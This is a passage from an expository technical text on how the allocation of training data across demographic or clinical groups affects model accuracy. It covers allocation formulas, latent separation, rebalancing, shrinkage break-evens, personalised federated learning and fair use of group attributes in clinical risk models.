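Because the budget is fixed, the loss for everyone else rises slightly, by about 0.001 if they also have σ² = 1. Rolf and colleagues show that, when p is the same for all groups, the population's average loss is lowest when each group's allocation is proportional to (γσ²)^(1/(p+1)), where γ is its share of the population. With p = 0.5 and equal values of σ², a group that makes up 5% of the population should get about 12% of the training data. Giving small groups more than their share can therefore reduce the average loss. But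 if the small group has σ² = 0.1 and everyone else has σ² = 1, its best allocation is only about 3%.

The formula is more useful for understanding the trade-off than for calculating an allocation. When Rolf and colleagues fitted it to five datasets, the curves followed the overall trends, but quite different constants fitted the same data about equally well. In the skin-image data, images from older patients helped with patients under 55, but images from patients under 55 helped little with older ones.

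They also tried using the formula to plan data collection. They fitted it to a pilot sample of 5,000 book reviews, half about history books and half about fantasy, and calculated the allocation that should minimise the higher of the two groups' losses. On average, this allocation did better than splitting the data equally or by population share. But across ten pilot samples, the recommended share for one group in a new set of 40,000 reviews ranged from almost 0% to 82%.

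### Groups whose allocation hardly matters

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, measured the effect of allocation for many divisions of the same data. They used four datasets, each with a yes-or-no task:

- whether a handwritten digit, coloured red or green, is even
- whether a chest X-ray shows fluid around the lungs
- whether a skin lesion is malignant
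- whether an online comment is toxic

They first trained a model on a random sample of each dataset, a step they call pretraining. For each way of splitting the data into two groups, they then fine-tuned the model on eleven training sets of equal size, raising one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. They repeated this nine times for each share, once for every combination of three pretrained models and three samples of the data.

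Alloula and colleagues fitted a straight line to each group's accuracy. Its slope is roughly how much accuracy the group gains as its allocation goes from 0% to 100%. They also tried Rolf and colleagues' formula, but its constants were too unstable, partly because some groups gained nothing from a larger allocation. The slopes for individual groups ranged from 0 to 0.14, or 14 percentage points. The table gives some of these slopes in percentage points, averaged over the two groups in each split.

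| Data | Split by | Full fine-tuning | Last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Frontal or side view | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| | Portable or fixed scanner | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| | Age | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| | Gender | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| | Random | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Skin images | Source of the image | 12.9 | 2.0 |
| | Place on the body | 8.2 | 1.0 |
| | Sex | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| | Age | 4.9 | −1.1 |
| | Random | −1.0 | −0.1 |
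| Online comments | Mention of sexual orientation | 9.4 | 0.0 |
| | Mention of race | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| | Random | 0.8 | −0.1 |

For the woman with the bedside X-ray, other portable X-rays would therefore help more than X-rays of other older patients. The chest X-ray model did about equally well on older patients whether its fine-tuning data contained only older patients or none. The skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its fine-tuning data included none from that source. Age also mattered more in skin images than in chest X-rays, so a division that is irrelevant for one task may matter for another.

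A group allocated 0% of the fine-tuning data could still have appeared in the pretraining data. The chest X-ray model had been pretrained on 33,237 images of patients of all ages, more than the 22,353 used for fine-tuning. Alloula and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment without pretraining, and the same kinds of group were still sensitive.

They then tested three common explanations of why some groups gain more than others: the group was rare in the pretraining data, the pretrained model was inaccurate on it, or one answer was much more common than the other within it. None held across all the datasets. For example, patients with medical support devices appeared in only about a fifth of the pretraining X-rays, yet a larger allocation hardly reduced the model's loss on them.

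These results don't rule out the explanations for individual datasets. In the online comments, the change in a group's loss correlated at 0.93 with the model's initial accuracy on the group and at −0.95 with the group's class imbalance. In the chest X-rays, the change in loss correlated at 0.52 with initial accuracy. In the skin images, none of the three factors had a correlation stronger than about 0.1 in either direction.

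### Separation inside the pretrained model

Alloula and colleagues propose a different explanation, the latent separation hypothesis, in which a group's share of the training data matters when the pretrained model represents the two groups differently. If the model's features for a sick older patient are similar to those for a sick younger patient, a head trained on one age group should also work for the other.

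The clearest example is the handwritten digits, where a model had to decide whether a digit was even. This requires recognising the digit but not its colour. The features of low and high digits differed about twice as much as those of red and green digits, and only the allocation of low and high digits affected accuracy. Both splits had equal group sizes, initial accuracy and class balance, so under the three older explanations, allocation should have mattered equally in both.

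Alloula and colleagues measured the separation between the two groups' features with the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The researchers measured it separately for each correct answer, for example by comparing healthy older patients with healthy younger ones.

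They also proved a theorem about this distance. It assumes that the features stay fixed, that two heads learn from training sets that differ only in the groups' allocations, and that both face the same test data. If the distance between the groups is at most ε for each correct answer, then a group's accuracy under the two heads can differ by at most

2ε + the difference in overall accuracy.

The proof treats each head as dividing the possible features into a "yes" region and a "no" region. If the two groups have similar features, the fraction of a group that falls in any region is within ε of the fraction for everyone. This is true for both heads, so the bound includes 2ε. If ε is 0.05 and overall accuracy is the same, the group's accuracy can change by at most 10 points.

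The theorem guarantees a small effect when the separation is small, but not a large effect when it is large. It also applies only when the features are fixed, as in the last column of the table, where no effect is larger than 2 points. The large effects occurred in full fine-tuning, which the theorem doesn't cover, so the evidence there is a correlation between separation and sensitivity. This correlation ranged from 0.33 to 0.93 across the datasets and distance measures in full fine-tuning and training from scratch. ε is also difficult to measure. Alloula and colleagues averaged the distances for individual features, which can give a much smaller value than the distance between the full sets of features that the theorem requires.

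The split between trunk and limb lesions in the skin images is an exception. The two groups were about as close in the model's features as two random groups, but this split had the second-largest effect in that dataset. The distances for the skin images may be inaccurate, because the test set had only 1,000 images and the smallest group had 60.

Alloula and colleagues tested whether separation causes the sensitivity by adding a penalty during pretraining that pulled the groups' features together in chest X-rays. Separation fell by about 13%, and the average slope fell from 1 percentage point to 0. But overall accuracy also fell, from 79.4% to 73.7%, so the penalty may have removed information the model could have learned to use. They call this evidence preliminary.

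The hypothesis worked better as a practical guide. Alloula and colleagues measured how far two large radiology models, CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, separated groups of chest X-rays before any fine-tuning. The distances were largest between groups split by type of image, followed by age, ethnicity and gender. As the hypothesis predicted, balancing the fine-tuning data by view or scanner raised average group accuracy by 2 to 3 points, while balancing by gender or race had little effect. Fine-tuning CheXagent with LoRA gave a similar result for view and sex.

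A developer could make this measurement before paying for new data, but it needs labelled examples from each group. The result also depends on how broadly the groups are defined. A model that is insensitive to the split between white and non-white patients could still be sensitive to differences between particular ethnic groups.

### When more data from other groups hurts

In the formula by Rolf and colleagues, data from other groups can never do harm, because the second term always falls as the total amount of data grows, but their own experiments include a counterexample. Of the 16,965 skin images in the full training set, 7,401 came from a single study that contained only benign lesions, and removing that study raised the AUROC on images from the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905.

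Adding a data source makes the training set larger but may also make it less like the patients the model will be used for. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (Shen, Raji and Chen, 2024) examined this problem with intensive care records. Suppose a hospital has 1,500 records and adds 1,500 from another hospital, whose data lie at distance d from its own. If the combined set's distance is the average of the two sources' distances, weighted by number of records, the training set moves from distance 0 to d/2. The added records then help only if the benefit of a larger sample outweighs the harm from the poorer match.

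One study trained models to predict death in intensive care at twelve US hospitals, with 1,500 training records from each. Adding data from hospital 443 raised the AUC at hospital 243 by 0.08 but lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01. Differences in the hospitals' patient demographics and death rates did not reliably predict how well a model would transfer.

Comparing the records directly worked somewhat better. Shen and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell which of two hospitals a record came from, and used its confidence as a score for how much the hospitals differ. This score had a correlation of −0.30 with the change in performance at the second hospital, so it explains only about 9% of the variation.

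Even this weak guide helped in choosing several hospitals at once. At hospital 199, a model trained on the hospital's own data had an AUC of 0.842. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised the AUC to 0.855, while adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. Adding a mixture of data from all the hospitals made no difference. At hospital 443, however, even data from the three least similar hospitals slightly improved a neural network.

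Choosing similar hospitals did not reliably help the worst-served group. Its accuracy rose from 58% to 83% at hospital 443, but fell from 75% to 50% at hospital 199. Shen and colleagues think small samples probably explain the fall. Hospital 199 had only 42 Black patients out of 2,529, so a test sample of 400 would include about seven. Different predictions for two of them could change the group's accuracy by about 25 points.

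Dividing image data by geography can have much larger effects. *DataS^3* (Hulkund, Maalouf and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of five datasets for choosing training data to suit a specific use, such as recognising trees in Los Angeles or household objects in Nigeria. For wildlife photographs, the hand-picked subset included only images from cameras within 100 kilometres of those in the target region, and excluded species that do not occur there. Across the benchmark, models trained on hand-picked subsets of this kind outperformed models trained on all the available data by up to 51.3%.

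Removing the absent species also rules out many wrong answers, which may explain part of the gain for wildlife. The subsets also relied on information such as GPS locations, which the benchmark withholds from the methods it tests. Existing data-selection methods, when given only a sample of images from the target, consistently failed to find subsets suited to it.

### What rebalancing achieves

The strongest evidence for rebalancing comes from data in which an irrelevant attribute is correlated with the correct answer. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, 24% of the women but only 2% of the men have blond hair. A model trained to recognise blond hair can therefore be right most of the time by judging a person's sex, but it will often be wrong about blond men.

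Idrissi and colleagues compared ways to prevent this on CelebA and three other datasets. They defined each group by both the attribute and the correct answer, so blond men and other men are separate groups. Subsampling discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest, which keeps about 5,500 of CelebA's 162,770 photographs. Reweighting keeps all the examples but draws them so that each group appears equally often in training.

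Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, instead minimises the highest average loss of any group. During training, it gives more weight to the groups on which the model currently does worst. The table shows accuracy for the worst-served group, in per cent.

| Dataset and task | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Subsampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA: blond hair | 79.7 | 84.3 | 85.6 | 86.9 |
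| Waterbirds: water bird or land bird | 85.5 | 87.6 | 89.1 | 87.1 |
| MultiNLI: how two sentences are related | 67.6 | 69.6 | 68.9 | 78.0 |
| CivilComments: toxic comments | 61.3 | 72.0 | 71.8 | 69.9 |
| **Average** | 73.5 | 78.4 | 78.8 | 80.5 |

Subsampling was on average less than 2 points behind group DRO and trained about seven times faster. The exception is MultiNLI, where sentence pairs containing words such as "no" and "never" are more likely to be contradictions. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that group DRO has an advantage there because these misleading words appear in only a small part of the data.

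Discarding 97% of the photographs helps because most of them train the model to link hair colour with sex. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) gives a theoretical reason for a simple linear classifier, the support vector machine. The most extreme examples determine this classifier's boundary, and a large group has more of them. The paper proves that when extreme values are common, cutting all groups to the same size lowers the error of the worst-served group.

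Just Train Twice, which infers groups from the model's errors, averaged 74.1%, hardly better than ordinary training. Reweighting the answers alone, without any group labels, averaged 76.2%. Group labels were most important for choosing the training settings and when to stop training. When Idrissi and colleagues made these choices by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, results fell by 10 to 24 points, more than any method had gained. A developer with a limited budget for labelling groups should therefore label the validation data first.

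These gains are consistent with the chest X-ray results because the two teams defined groups differently. Balancing the numbers of blond men, blond women, other men and other women removes the link between sex and hair colour. Alloula and colleagues changed the proportion of older patients, which leaves the link between age and disease in the data unchanged.

Rebalancing also cannot fully make up for data that a developer never collected. Rolf and colleagues found that reweighting and group DRO helped most when a group's share of the training data was very small, but helped less than a good allocation of the data across groups would have. Reweighting had little effect on two of their datasets and made predictions of book ratings worse. Large weights on a small group make the model depend on very few people, as in the previous section's example with 32 people from the target state.

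Last-layer retraining applies the same idea to an already trained model, through linear probing on balanced data, and takes little compute. *Last Layer Re-training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2023) is one of several papers that Alloula and colleagues cite as reporting large improvements from balancing. As its title indicates, it concerns cases like CelebA, where the features may already contain the right information but the head relies on the wrong part of it. In Alloula and colleagues' data, changing the mix of groups used to train the last layer changed accuracy by at most 2 points.

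### Adding more patients from the same group

A hospital whose model does badly on Black patients might add records from another hospital with many Black patients. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) tested this in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, using the same intensive care database as Shen and colleagues. They started with 1,000 records from each of twelve hospitals, added 1,000 from another hospital or more from the same one, and measured the change in accuracy for each racial group. The table gives the average changes, in percentage points, for the best, median and worst additions.

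| Group | Best addition | Median addition | Worst addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +4.2 | +0.6 | −4.1 |
| White | +2.3 | +0.7 | −3.4 |
| Other | +6.1 | +1.2 | −3.4 |

The best additions look better here than they would in practice, because Tan and colleagues identified them by their results on the test patients. A hospital would have to predict which additions would help before seeing such results. Accuracy for a group did not reliably improve when the group made up a larger share of the training data or when more of its patients were added. Choosing hospitals where the group's records were similar did not reliably help either, although similarity had helped somewhat to predict overall AUC in the earlier study.

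Recalibrating the model's predicted probabilities after training did not remove the risk. Tan and colleagues recommend combining it with careful selection of data, and this raised the best result for patients recorded as "other" from +6.1 to +8.7. But the worst result for the same group fell from −3.4 to −13.0, and the worst result for Black patients fell from −4.1 to −5.9.

Only the mean discrepancy tracked the changes in accuracy. This is the difference between the proportion of a group that the model predicts will have the outcome and the proportion that does. If a model predicts that 2% of a group will die and 8% die, the discrepancy is 6 percentage points. Accuracy rose when added training data reduced this discrepancy.

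Part of this relation is true by definition. A model that predicts that 2% of patients will die when 8% do must be wrong about at least 6% of them, so a large discrepancy rules out high accuracy. Calculating the discrepancy requires training the model on the added data and testing it on labelled patients from the group, and a hospital that has done this can measure the model's accuracy on the group directly.

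## One shared model or a separate model for each group

Adding outside records lowered accuracy for some groups in Tan and colleagues' experiments, so a hospital might prefer to fit a model to one group's patients alone. Rolf and colleagues' allocation formula does not cover this choice, because it assumes a single shared model. A separate model can match the group more closely, but it is fitted to less data. This trade-off is easiest to calculate when the model is one number, such as the group's average blood pressure.

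### The break-even for a single average

Suppose a hospital has measured n_g members of group g, and individual values have a standard deviation of σ. The average of those measurements estimates the group's true average with an expected squared error of σ²/n_g. The hospital could instead use the average over all its patients, which has almost no sampling error because there are so many of them. If the group's true average differs from the overall one by δ, the squared error of this shared estimate is about δ².

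The two errors are equal when

n_g = σ²/δ².

With σ = 1 and δ = 0.2, the break-even is 25 people. Below that, the shared average is the better estimate, even though the hospital knows it is slightly wrong for the group. If δ were 0.4, the break-even would be about 6.

The hospital can also blend the two, giving weight w to the group's own average and 1 − w to the shared one. The expected squared error is then w²σ²/n_g + (1 − w)²δ², which is lowest at

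w = δ² / (δ² + σ²/n_g).

Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls the group's estimate towards the shared one. The pull is strong when the group is small or similar to everyone else. These are the errors for σ = 1 and δ = 0.2:

| People in the group | Separate | Shared | Best weight w | Best blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.040 | 0.29 | 0.029 |
| 25 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.50 | 0.020 |
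| 100 | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.80 | 0.008 |

The best blend has a lower error than either alternative at every size. Grimberg, Hartley and colleagues (2021) proved in *Optimal Model Averaging* that, under very weak assumptions, some blending always improves on a group's own average. With 100 people, for example, lowering w from 1 to 0.99 cuts the sampling error by 0.0002 and adds only 0.000004 from the mismatch.

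But w depends on δ, which the hospital does not know. The difference it observes between the two averages includes sampling error, so its square is on average δ² + σ²/n_g. For a group of 10, this is 0.14 when the true δ² is 0.04. A hospital with many groups can average these squares across groups and subtract σ²/n_g, which gives a fair estimate of δ² for a typical group.

A weight that suits the typical group can increase the error for an unusual one. If a group of 10 has a δ of 0.6 and the hospital uses the typical weight of 0.29, the group's error is about 0.19, compared with 0.10 if the hospital had used only the group's own average.

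### How quickly division uses up the data

Suppose the hospital has records of 10,000 people and divides them by k yes-or-no attributes, such as sex or smoking. If every attribute splits every group in half, there are 2^k groups of 10,000/2^k people. Eight attributes leave about 39 people in each group, and nine leave about 20. If δ stays at 0.2, separate averages with eight attributes are better than the shared average, but with nine they are worse.

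Real attributes rarely split people in half, so the smallest groups have too little data after far fewer attributes. If each attribute applies to 20% of people, independently of the others, four attributes divide 10,000 people into groups ranging from 16 to 4,096.

However, δ may change, because a finer division can reveal differences that a broader group's average hides. Suppose older patients differ from the overall average by 0.2, but half of them differ by 0.5 and the other half by −0.1. The first half needs only 4 people to justify a separate average, and the second half needs 100. This split raises the average squared difference from 0.04 to 0.13. Splitting by an irrelevant attribute would leave it at 0.04 and still halve the data for each group.

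If each new attribute mattered as much as the first, raising or lowering the average by 0.2, the typical δ² after k attributes would be 0.04k. Separate averages would then remain more accurate than a shared one until the thirteenth attribute, when groups have about one person each. Growth in δ can therefore delay the break-even point, but not for long, because each new attribute adds the same amount to δ² but halves the number of people per group. Developers also tend to start with the attributes that matter most, so later ones probably add less.

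When the effects of the attributes add up, the hospital can estimate a baseline and nine effects from all 10,000 people, then add to the baseline the effects that apply to a given patient. This uses the data far more efficiently than estimating a separate average for each group, but the estimates will be wrong if a combination of attributes has an effect of its own.

### Models with many weights

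A model that consists of p averages has a total sampling error of pσ²/n_g, so the break-even rises to pσ²/δ², where δ² is now the total squared difference over all p averages. With 100 averages and δ² still 0.04, a separate model needs 2,500 people to break even. If each of the 100 averages differs by 0.2, δ² is 4 and the break-even returns to 25. A group that differs in only a few averages is the hardest to serve with a fully separate model, because the hospital has to estimate all the others again for no benefit.

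Starting from a pretrained model avoids some of this problem. A developer can freeze most of the network and train only a head or a LoRA adapter on the group's data, which leaves fewer weights to estimate. Stopping fine-tuning early also works somewhat like shrinkage, since the weights move only part of the way from their starting values. WiSE-FT does this explicitly by averaging the starting and fine-tuned weights, with α in the role of w.

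But a good pretrained model may already suit the group, which makes δ smaller and raises the break-even. So whether pretraining favours separate models depends on the case. Jang and colleagues' model gained so much from a few local patients probably because it fitted local patients so poorly at first. The formula is only a rough guide here, since a deep network's error depends on its weights in a more complicated way than the formula assumes.

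### What theory guarantees about borrowed data

The error bound that Zeng and colleagues used for moving models between states comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. A simpler version covers a model trained on one group, the source, and used on another, the target. Apart from a term for sampling error,

error in the target group ≤ error in the source group + d + λ.

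The value d is the largest difference between the two groups in how often two models disagree, over all pairs of models of the chosen type. A developer can estimate d without labels by training a classifier to tell the two groups apart, as Shen and colleagues did with hospitals. If the classifier does badly, d is probably small. Estimating λ, the lowest total error of any single model across both groups, requires labels from the target group.

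This bound can be very loose. For the model in the earlier example that predicted a high income for every nurse, the source error is 30%, d is 0 and λ is 90%. The bound is therefore 120%, twice the true error of 60%.

When a developer trains on both groups, the best weight for the source data depends on how much target data there is. Ben-David and colleagues calculated the weight that minimises their bound and found a break-even much like σ²/δ². Once the number of target examples reaches roughly

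(complexity of the model) / (d + λ)²,

the best weight on the source data is zero. The complexity of a linear classifier is about the number of its weights. In their example, with a complexity of 1,601 and a total distance of 0.715, the break-even is about 3,130 target examples. Beyond it, according to the bound, even unlimited source data would not help.

This seems to contradict Grimberg and colleagues, who found that some blending always helps. The harm from the other group's data enters the two calculations differently. A small weight 1 − w on the shared estimate adds only (1 − w)²δ² to the squared error of an average. In the bound by Ben-David and colleagues, the harm is proportional to the weight, so it can outweigh the benefit even when the weight is small. Their break-even point is also where the bound stops improving, and the true error may behave differently.

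They compared the bound with the real errors of a linear model that classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative. The target was clothing reviews, and the sources were reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchenware. More distant sources gave higher errors, and the weight that minimised an approximate version of the bound also gave a low test error in every case they show. But for books and DVDs the distance alone was above one half, so the bound could not guarantee better results than guessing. They also ignored λ, which is reasonable for reviews because words of praise mean much the same for any product, but would be less reasonable where groups give different answers to the same question.

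Their theory also covers several sources. Suppose hospital A treats mostly young patients, B mostly old ones, and C both. A mixture of A's and B's data may resemble C's patients more closely than either hospital's data alone. One version of the bound uses the distance between C's data and the mixture, so the bound on error can be lower for the mixture than for either source alone.

*A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) compares two ways of training models for many groups that each need a good one. The first is federated learning, in which groups such as hospitals train a model together without exchanging records. In its basic form, FedAvg, each hospital trains on its own data and sends updated weights to a server, which averages them into one shared model. The second is purely local training, in which each hospital trains a separate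 model on its own data alone.

Suppose there are m groups with n examples each, and each group has its own ideal weights. R² is the average squared distance between these weights and their mean, so R plays the role of δ. A model's excess error is its loss above that of the group's ideal model. This error is of order 1/(mn) + R² for the shared model and 1/n for the local models. The theorem shows that, in the worst case for a given R, no method can improve on the shared model by more than a constant factor when R² is below about 1/n, or on local training when R² is above it. The threshold n = 1/R² has the same form as the break-even for a single average.

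The proof assumes that the groups are similar in size and that the loss is bounded and smooth, with a single, clearly curved minimum. Logistic regression, a simple model for yes-or-no answers, meets the conditions on the loss if its inputs and weights are bounded, but deep networks do not.

The theorem also ignores constant factors, which can matter a great deal in practice. At the break-even of 25 people in the first example, the separate and shared averages both have an error of 0.04, and the best blend has an error of 0.02. The better of the two averages never has more than twice the error of the best blend, so all three are equally good by the theorem's standard, although a hospital might reasonably care about halving the error.

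A developer can apply the result without knowing R by training both kinds of model and keeping the one with the lower test error. Chen and colleagues recommend the two as a starting point but warn against treating either as sufficient. The journal version, *Minimax Estimation for Personalized Federated Learning* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023), calls the result an "approximate" alternative. It adds a third option, training a shared model and then fine-tuning it on each group's data, which is also close to optimal under some further conditions. This supports common practice, but only for models simple enough to meet the theorem's assumptions.

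### Clusters, partial pooling and separate heads

An average level of difference such as R cannot show that some groups are nearly identical. Suppose there are 20 groups of 10 people, with σ = 1, and that ten groups have a true average of 0 while the other ten have a true average of 1. Separate averages have an error of 0.10. The shared average is close to 0.5, which is wrong for everyone, and has an error of about 0.25. One average for each cluster of ten groups has an error of 0.01.

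Zhao, Wang and Lin (2023), in *The Aggregation–Heterogeneity Trade-off in Federated Learning*, use a similar two-cluster case to show that fully shared and fully local training can both be poor choices. They let each group k put its own weight w_kj on the data of every group j, and prove that its squared error is at most

C₁ · Σ w_kj · (distance between k and j)² + C₂ · σ² · Σ w_kj²/n_j,

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. The first sum is small if the weight stays on similar groups, and the second is small if it is spread over many people. The best compromise, under their assumptions, is to pool each group with a certain number of its nearest neighbours. That number grows with the noise and with the number of groups, and shrinks as each group gets more data of its own.

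The method needs to know which groups are neighbours. Zhao and colleagues prove that without this knowledge, no method can guarantee a faster rate of improvement than separate training, however many groups there are. In the example with 20 groups, if a developer knew the two cluster averages exactly and assigned each group to a cluster by its own 10 measurements, about 6% of groups would land in the wrong one. Each would have a squared error of 1, so the average error would be about 0.06. This is better than separate averages but much worse than clustering could have achieved. Outside information, such as which hospitals use the same scanner, could reduce these mistakes.

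Partial pooling keeps a separate model for each group but penalises its distance from a shared one. FedProx, a common method of this kind, trains each group's weights w_g and the shared weights w₀ together, by minimising the average over groups of

loss of group g + (c/2)·‖w_g − w₀‖².

If c is 0, the groups train separately, and as c grows, the models merge into one. For a single average with squared loss, the result is the blend described above, with w = 1/(1 + c). The best c for the group of 10 people is 2.5. When groups differ moderately, Chen and colleagues could prove only a weaker guarantee for FedProx than for the better of separate training and one shared model. They suspect that this gap comes from their proof and that FedProx is optimal.

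Another drawback of training together is that sites must exchange weights. *Understanding the Statistical Accuracy-Communication Trade-off in Personalized Federated Learning with Minimax Guarantees* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) analyses methods that learn shared and local models at the same time. Purely local training needs no communication, so collaboration has to improve accuracy enough to justify the communication it requires.

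A third design trains one feature extractor on data from all groups and gives each group its own last layer, or head. If the extractor produces 1,000 features, a yes-or-no task requires only about 1,000 weights to be fitted to each group's own data, and the rest are fitted to everyone's data. Separate heads can handle groups that answer the same question differently, provided that the shared features contain the information each group needs.

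*Federated learning for fair autism spectrum disorder screening across age-heterogeneous populations* tests this design, under the name FedPer, on children, adolescents and adults. FedAvg improved quickly at first, but its accuracy began to oscillate after about 35 to 45 rounds of training. The study attributes this to FedAvg weighting each group by its size, which gives large, unusual groups a strong influence on the shared model. FedPer and another personalised method settled in fewer rounds, which shortens training but does not by itself make the final models more accurate for every age group.

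Size weighting also affects which group gains more from a separate model. If the averages of two groups of 900 and 100 people differ by 0.5, the combined average is 0.05 from the large group's average and 0.45 from the small group's. The small group therefore has more to gain from its own model, but it has less data to fit one.

### When using the group as an input does harm

The simplest way to personalise a model is to give one shared model the group as an extra input. Many clinical risk scores use age, sex or race this way. *When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) shows that the extra input can make predictions worse for some of the groups that supply it, even though training can ignore an input that is useless.

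They propose two conditions for the fair use of a group attribute. Let R_g(h) be the error of model h for group g, h₀ the generic model trained without the attribute, and h_g the personalised model when it receives g as the group. For every group g, and every other group g′, the conditions are:

- R_g(h_g) ≤ R_g(h₀), which they call rationality: the group does at least as well as with the generic model.
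- R_g(h_g) ≤ R_g(h_g′), which they call envy-freeness: the group does at least as well as it would by claiming to be any other group.

The first condition holds exactly when the benefit of personalisation is zero or more. The second matters when people report their own attributes. If both hold, members of a group can expect the most accurate predictions when they tell the truth, so they have no reason to lie or withhold the information. To check the conditions, a developer needs to train only one extra model, the generic one. Both conditions concern averages, so some individuals in a group can still get less accurate predictions from personalisation.

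The first example is a logistic regression that screens 1,152 people for obstructive sleep apnoea, a condition in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. These are its errors on the training data, in per cent, with and without age and sex as inputs:

| Group | People | Generic model | Personalised model | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1 | 26.8 | +11.3 |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9 | 26.7 | −2.8 |
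| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3 | 29.1 | +1.2 |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4 | 15.2 | +0.2 |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3 | 21.9 | −2.6 |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0 | 8.2 | +2.8 |
| **Everyone** | 1,152 | 20.4 | 19.4 | +1.0 |

Overall error fell by one point, but it rose for younger men and older women. The increases amount to wrong predictions for about one more man and three more women, so this table alone is weak evidence of harm. On people outside the training data, adding age and sex to the same kind of model raised overall error by 1.0 point.

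A constructed example proves that such harm does not require bad luck or a small sample. Suppose the only useful information is a person's age group and sex, and the correct answers and errors are as follows:

| Group | People | Correct answer | Errors, generic model | Errors, personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young women | 24 | No | 0 | 24 |
| Young men | 25 | Yes | 25 | 0 |
| Older women | 25 | Yes | 25 | 0 |
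| Older men | 27 | No | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | 101 | | 50 | 24 |

The generic model predicts "no" for everyone, because "no" is correct for 51 of the 101 people. The personalised model is linear. It begins with a starting score, adds one number if the person is young and another if the person is female, and predicts "yes" if the total is above zero. To predict correctly for older men, the starting score must be below zero. To predict correctly for young men and older women, each addition must be large enough on its own to bring the score above zero. A young woman receives both additions, so her score is also above zero and the model wrongly predicts "yes" for her.

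Any linear model must therefore fail at least one of the four groups. Training produces a model that fails the young women because there are only 24 of them. Total errors fall from 50 to 24, but errors on the young women rise from 0 to 24. A young woman would get the right answer by claiming to be an older man, so the model violates both conditions. It fails because it assumes that the effects of age and sex are additive. Giving the model a separate input for each combination of age and sex would solve the problem, as would training four separate models.

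The way developers choose between models can also cause harm, because they usually keep the one with the lowest overall error. If a model is limited to one of two diagnostic tests, and each group needs a different one, this rule can favour one group at the other's expense. Serving both groups well then requires more than one model.

Suriyakumar and colleagues tested three forms of personalisation on six clinical datasets. The first gave the model each attribute as a separate input, as in the sleep apnoea example. The second gave it an input for each combination of attributes, and the third used a separate model for every group. They fitted each kind on 80% of the people and tested it on the rest. The groups combined age and sex, except in the SAPS data, where they combined age and HIV status. The table gives the reduction in test error for logistic regression, in percentage points, compared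 with the generic model.

| Data | People | Groups | Attributes as inputs, overall | Separate models, overall | Separate models, best group | Separate models, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 181 | 4 | −1.3 | +2.6 | +10.6 | −8.4 |
| Sleep apnoea | 1,152 | 6 | −1.0 | +7.0 | +21.7 | −7.8 |
| Cardiac, eICU | 1,341 | 4 | −0.4 | −0.9 | +13.0 | −8.6 |
| Cardiac, MIMIC | 5,289 | 4 | +0.3 | +2.2 | +7.9 | 0.0 |
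| Intensive care, SAPS | 7,797 | 4 | 0.0 | +0.4 | +3.5 | −23.3 |
| Mortality, MIMIC | 25,366 | 6 | −0.2 | +3.2 | +20.8 | −0.6 |

Adding the attributes as inputs barely changed the overall error, raising it slightly on most datasets. Separate models did better overall on five of the six datasets, but at least one group usually did worse. The last column shows the benefit of personalisation, which was clearly negative on four datasets.

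The pattern partly fits the break-even calculation. On each of the three smallest datasets, some group did about 8 points worse with separate models. On the two MIMIC datasets, which average over 1,300 and 4,200 people per group, no group lost more than 0.6 points. The SAPS data are an exception, perhaps because one group has few patients despite the higher average. The results for the smallest datasets are imprecise. A fifth of the heart disease data is about 36 people, so the overall gain of 2.6 points there is about one patient.

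With the attributes as inputs, at least one group had a statistically significant violation of fair use in error rate on four of the six datasets, in AUC on five, and in the reliability of the predicted probabilities on five. Suriyakumar and colleagues used a 10% significance level, which allows up to one false alarm in ten tests, and checking both conditions for six groups takes 36 tests. Unless they corrected for multiple tests, some of these violations may be due to chance. In small groups, a real loss can also go undetected.

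They then audited a model that predicts death in intensive care for 2,066 patients with acute kidney injury, grouped by sex and race. With both attributes as inputs, the overall test error was 27.1%, 1.4 points lower than without them. Error fell by 8.1 points for white men, but rose by 2.7 points for Black men and 1.9 points for men of other races, and both increases were statistically significant. Men of other races could have lowered their error by 5.6 points by reporting a different race. Personalisation lowered the error for Black women by 3.5 points, but the model was still wrong for them 55.5% of the time.

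The simplest fix is to use the generic model for any group that the personalised one harms. This removes every violation of the first condition by definition, and it needs no further training. A hospital can also stop asking for an attribute that has no measurable benefit, which matters most for sensitive information such as HIV status or for tests that cost money.

A more ambitious fix is to also train a separate model for each group, then give each group whichever of the three models is most accurate for it. In the kidney data, separate models removed the losses for both groups of men. Black women gained between 33 and 37 points (the paper's table and text give different figures), which suggests the shared model fit them very badly. But the test set contained only about 413 patients in six groups. If Suriyakumar and colleagues chose each group's model by its results on those same patients,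 as their table suggests, the gains are probably smaller for new patients.

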